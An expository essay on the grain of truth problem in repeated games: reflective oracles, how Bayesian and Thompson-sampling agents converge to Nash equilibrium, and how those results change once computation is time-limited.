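In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each one plays optimally given its beliefs and those beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Beliefs contain a grain of truth if they initially give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. The class of strategies that the players consider possible must therefore include the strategies that are optimal given their beliefs. Finding a large class with this property is called the grain of truth problem.

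Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Consider the strategies "cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever", one for each t, along with the version that never defects first. A player who is certain that the opponent uses one of these strategies does best by using one too, whatever probabilities the player assigns to them. However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, leaves the optimal strategy outside the class.

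The usual obstacle for large classes is that a player who reasons about everyone in the class is more powerful than anyone in it. The same obstacle keeps a mixture over all computable predictors from being computable. Ordinary oracles don't help because, as Kusum notes, the best predictor for programs that use an oracle always needs a stronger oracle.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, introduced a different kind of oracle, which answers questions of the form "is the probability that program T prints a 1 on input x greater than p?" T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. If T might run forever, the oracle in effect divides the probability of that between the outputs 0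 and 1.

The oracle's random answers avoid the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program prints a 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, so the program would never print a 1. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, so the program would always print a 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. Logical induction avoids the same paradox by requiring traders to react continuously to prices.

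Leike and colleagues use the oracle to choose actions. To compare two actions, an agent asks about a program that prints a 1 with probability

½ (1 + value of the first action − value of the second),

and takes the first action if the oracle says that this is above 1/2. The agent therefore always takes the better action, and only the oracle's random answer decides a tie. In a single round of matching pennies, suppose each player knows the other's program. If the mismatcher favoured heads at all, the matcher would always show heads, and the mismatcher would then always show tails. Every other imbalance leads to a similar contradiction, so both players must show heads with probability exactly 1/2.

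The class of programs that can use the oracle includes every computable strategy, and Leike and colleagues prove that it also contains agents that act optimally given a mixture over the whole class. The predicting mixture is one of its own hypotheses. No diagonal sequence defeats this mixture. A program can query the oracle for the bit to which the mixture gives the higher probability and print the other one, but this program is in the class, so by dominance the mixture's expected regret against it is at most the program's description length, say 50 bits. Whenever the mixture gives one bit a higher probability, the program prints the other with certainty, which adds more than 1 bit to the mixture's regret. On average this happens fewer than 50 times, up to a constant. In all other rounds the forecast is exactly 1/2, and the program's output becomes more and more like fair coin tosses.

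Kusum has since constructed a mixture whose forecasts can replace the oracle, in the sense that the class consists of exactly the hypotheses computable from those forecasts.

### Convergence with a shared oracle

Nobody can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. Their search builds tables of answers. A table at level k covers the first k questions, with answer probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), so there are about 10^30 possible tables at level 10. The search checks each table for contradictions by running every program in its questions for k steps. If a table has no consistent extension to the next level, the search goes back and tries another. At every level the search eventually settles on one table, though nobody can tell when.

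In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this class to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, which the 2016 paper had not fully shown to hold. If the players know the game and give every strategy in the class a positive weight, their play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round eventually show heads about half the time.

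The result fails if Bayesian players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher who repeats heads, heads, tails forever against a mismatcher who always shows heads. The mismatcher wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win them all. If the mismatcher's prior gives a very high probability to never getting a reward again after showing tails once, it never shows tails and so never discovers that this belief is false. This can happen even when the prior gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

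Thompson sampling fixes this by adding exploration. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this in any computable game, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response tends to 1. These strategies are limit-computable. However, a best response is only the best a player can still do, so an agent that made the wrong first choice between "left" and "right" meets this standard perfectly.

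Several earlier theorems seemed to rule out such results. John Nachbar had shown that a class cannot have four plausible properties at once, and Wyeth and colleagues explain that their class lacks one of them because it contains random strategies that no deterministic member can imitate. One such strategy queries the oracle about program number t in round t and does the opposite, so every deterministic program eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

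Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young showed that after tiny random changes to the payoffs in matching pennies, heads and tails are almost never exactly equal in value, so rational players stop choosing at random and fail to learn. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real-number changes, and that the oracle can adjust the mixture to make the values exactly equal. This is a valid defence of the theorem, but it relies heavily on the oracle. All players must use the same one, which Wyeth and colleagues say in their conclusion is hard to justify for people, except perhaps for members of a common culture.

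### Which results survive a time limit?

Irreversible errors don't depend on computing time, so the examples apply unchanged to agents with a time limit. The form of Legg's bound that counts computing time as part of complexity also holds for these agents, because flipping an agent's guesses takes hardly longer than making them. AIXItl was designed for a time limit, but it matches only agents that are much faster than it is.

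Only some of the results about reflective oracles still hold. If a program could approximate the oracle's answer probabilities, another program could work out the oracle's answer to a question about itself and do the opposite with certainty. So no computable oracle is reflective for all programs, and stopping the search early leaves some answers wrong.

For a fixed limit of k steps and the first k questions, a consistent table exists, and a finite search will find one. If looking up an answer doesn't count toward the limit, players then have consistent expectations about each other within that range. But players who have to find the table themselves need far more than k steps, so they fall outside the class again. Wyeth and Hutter say the main limitation of the reflective version of AIXI is that it still assumes unlimited computation. The convergence theorems also give no rate, so they guarantee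 nothing by any particular round.

A time limit can even make matching pennies easier to play well. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, a player can pick a secret seed and play the generator's output. Its play is then deterministic, yet no fast opponent wins noticeably more than half the rounds until it has had time to find the seed. Two such players with independent seeds do about as well as at the equilibrium, without an oracle. But they have to know in advance that the right strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, whereas the players in the convergence theorems learn this strategy.
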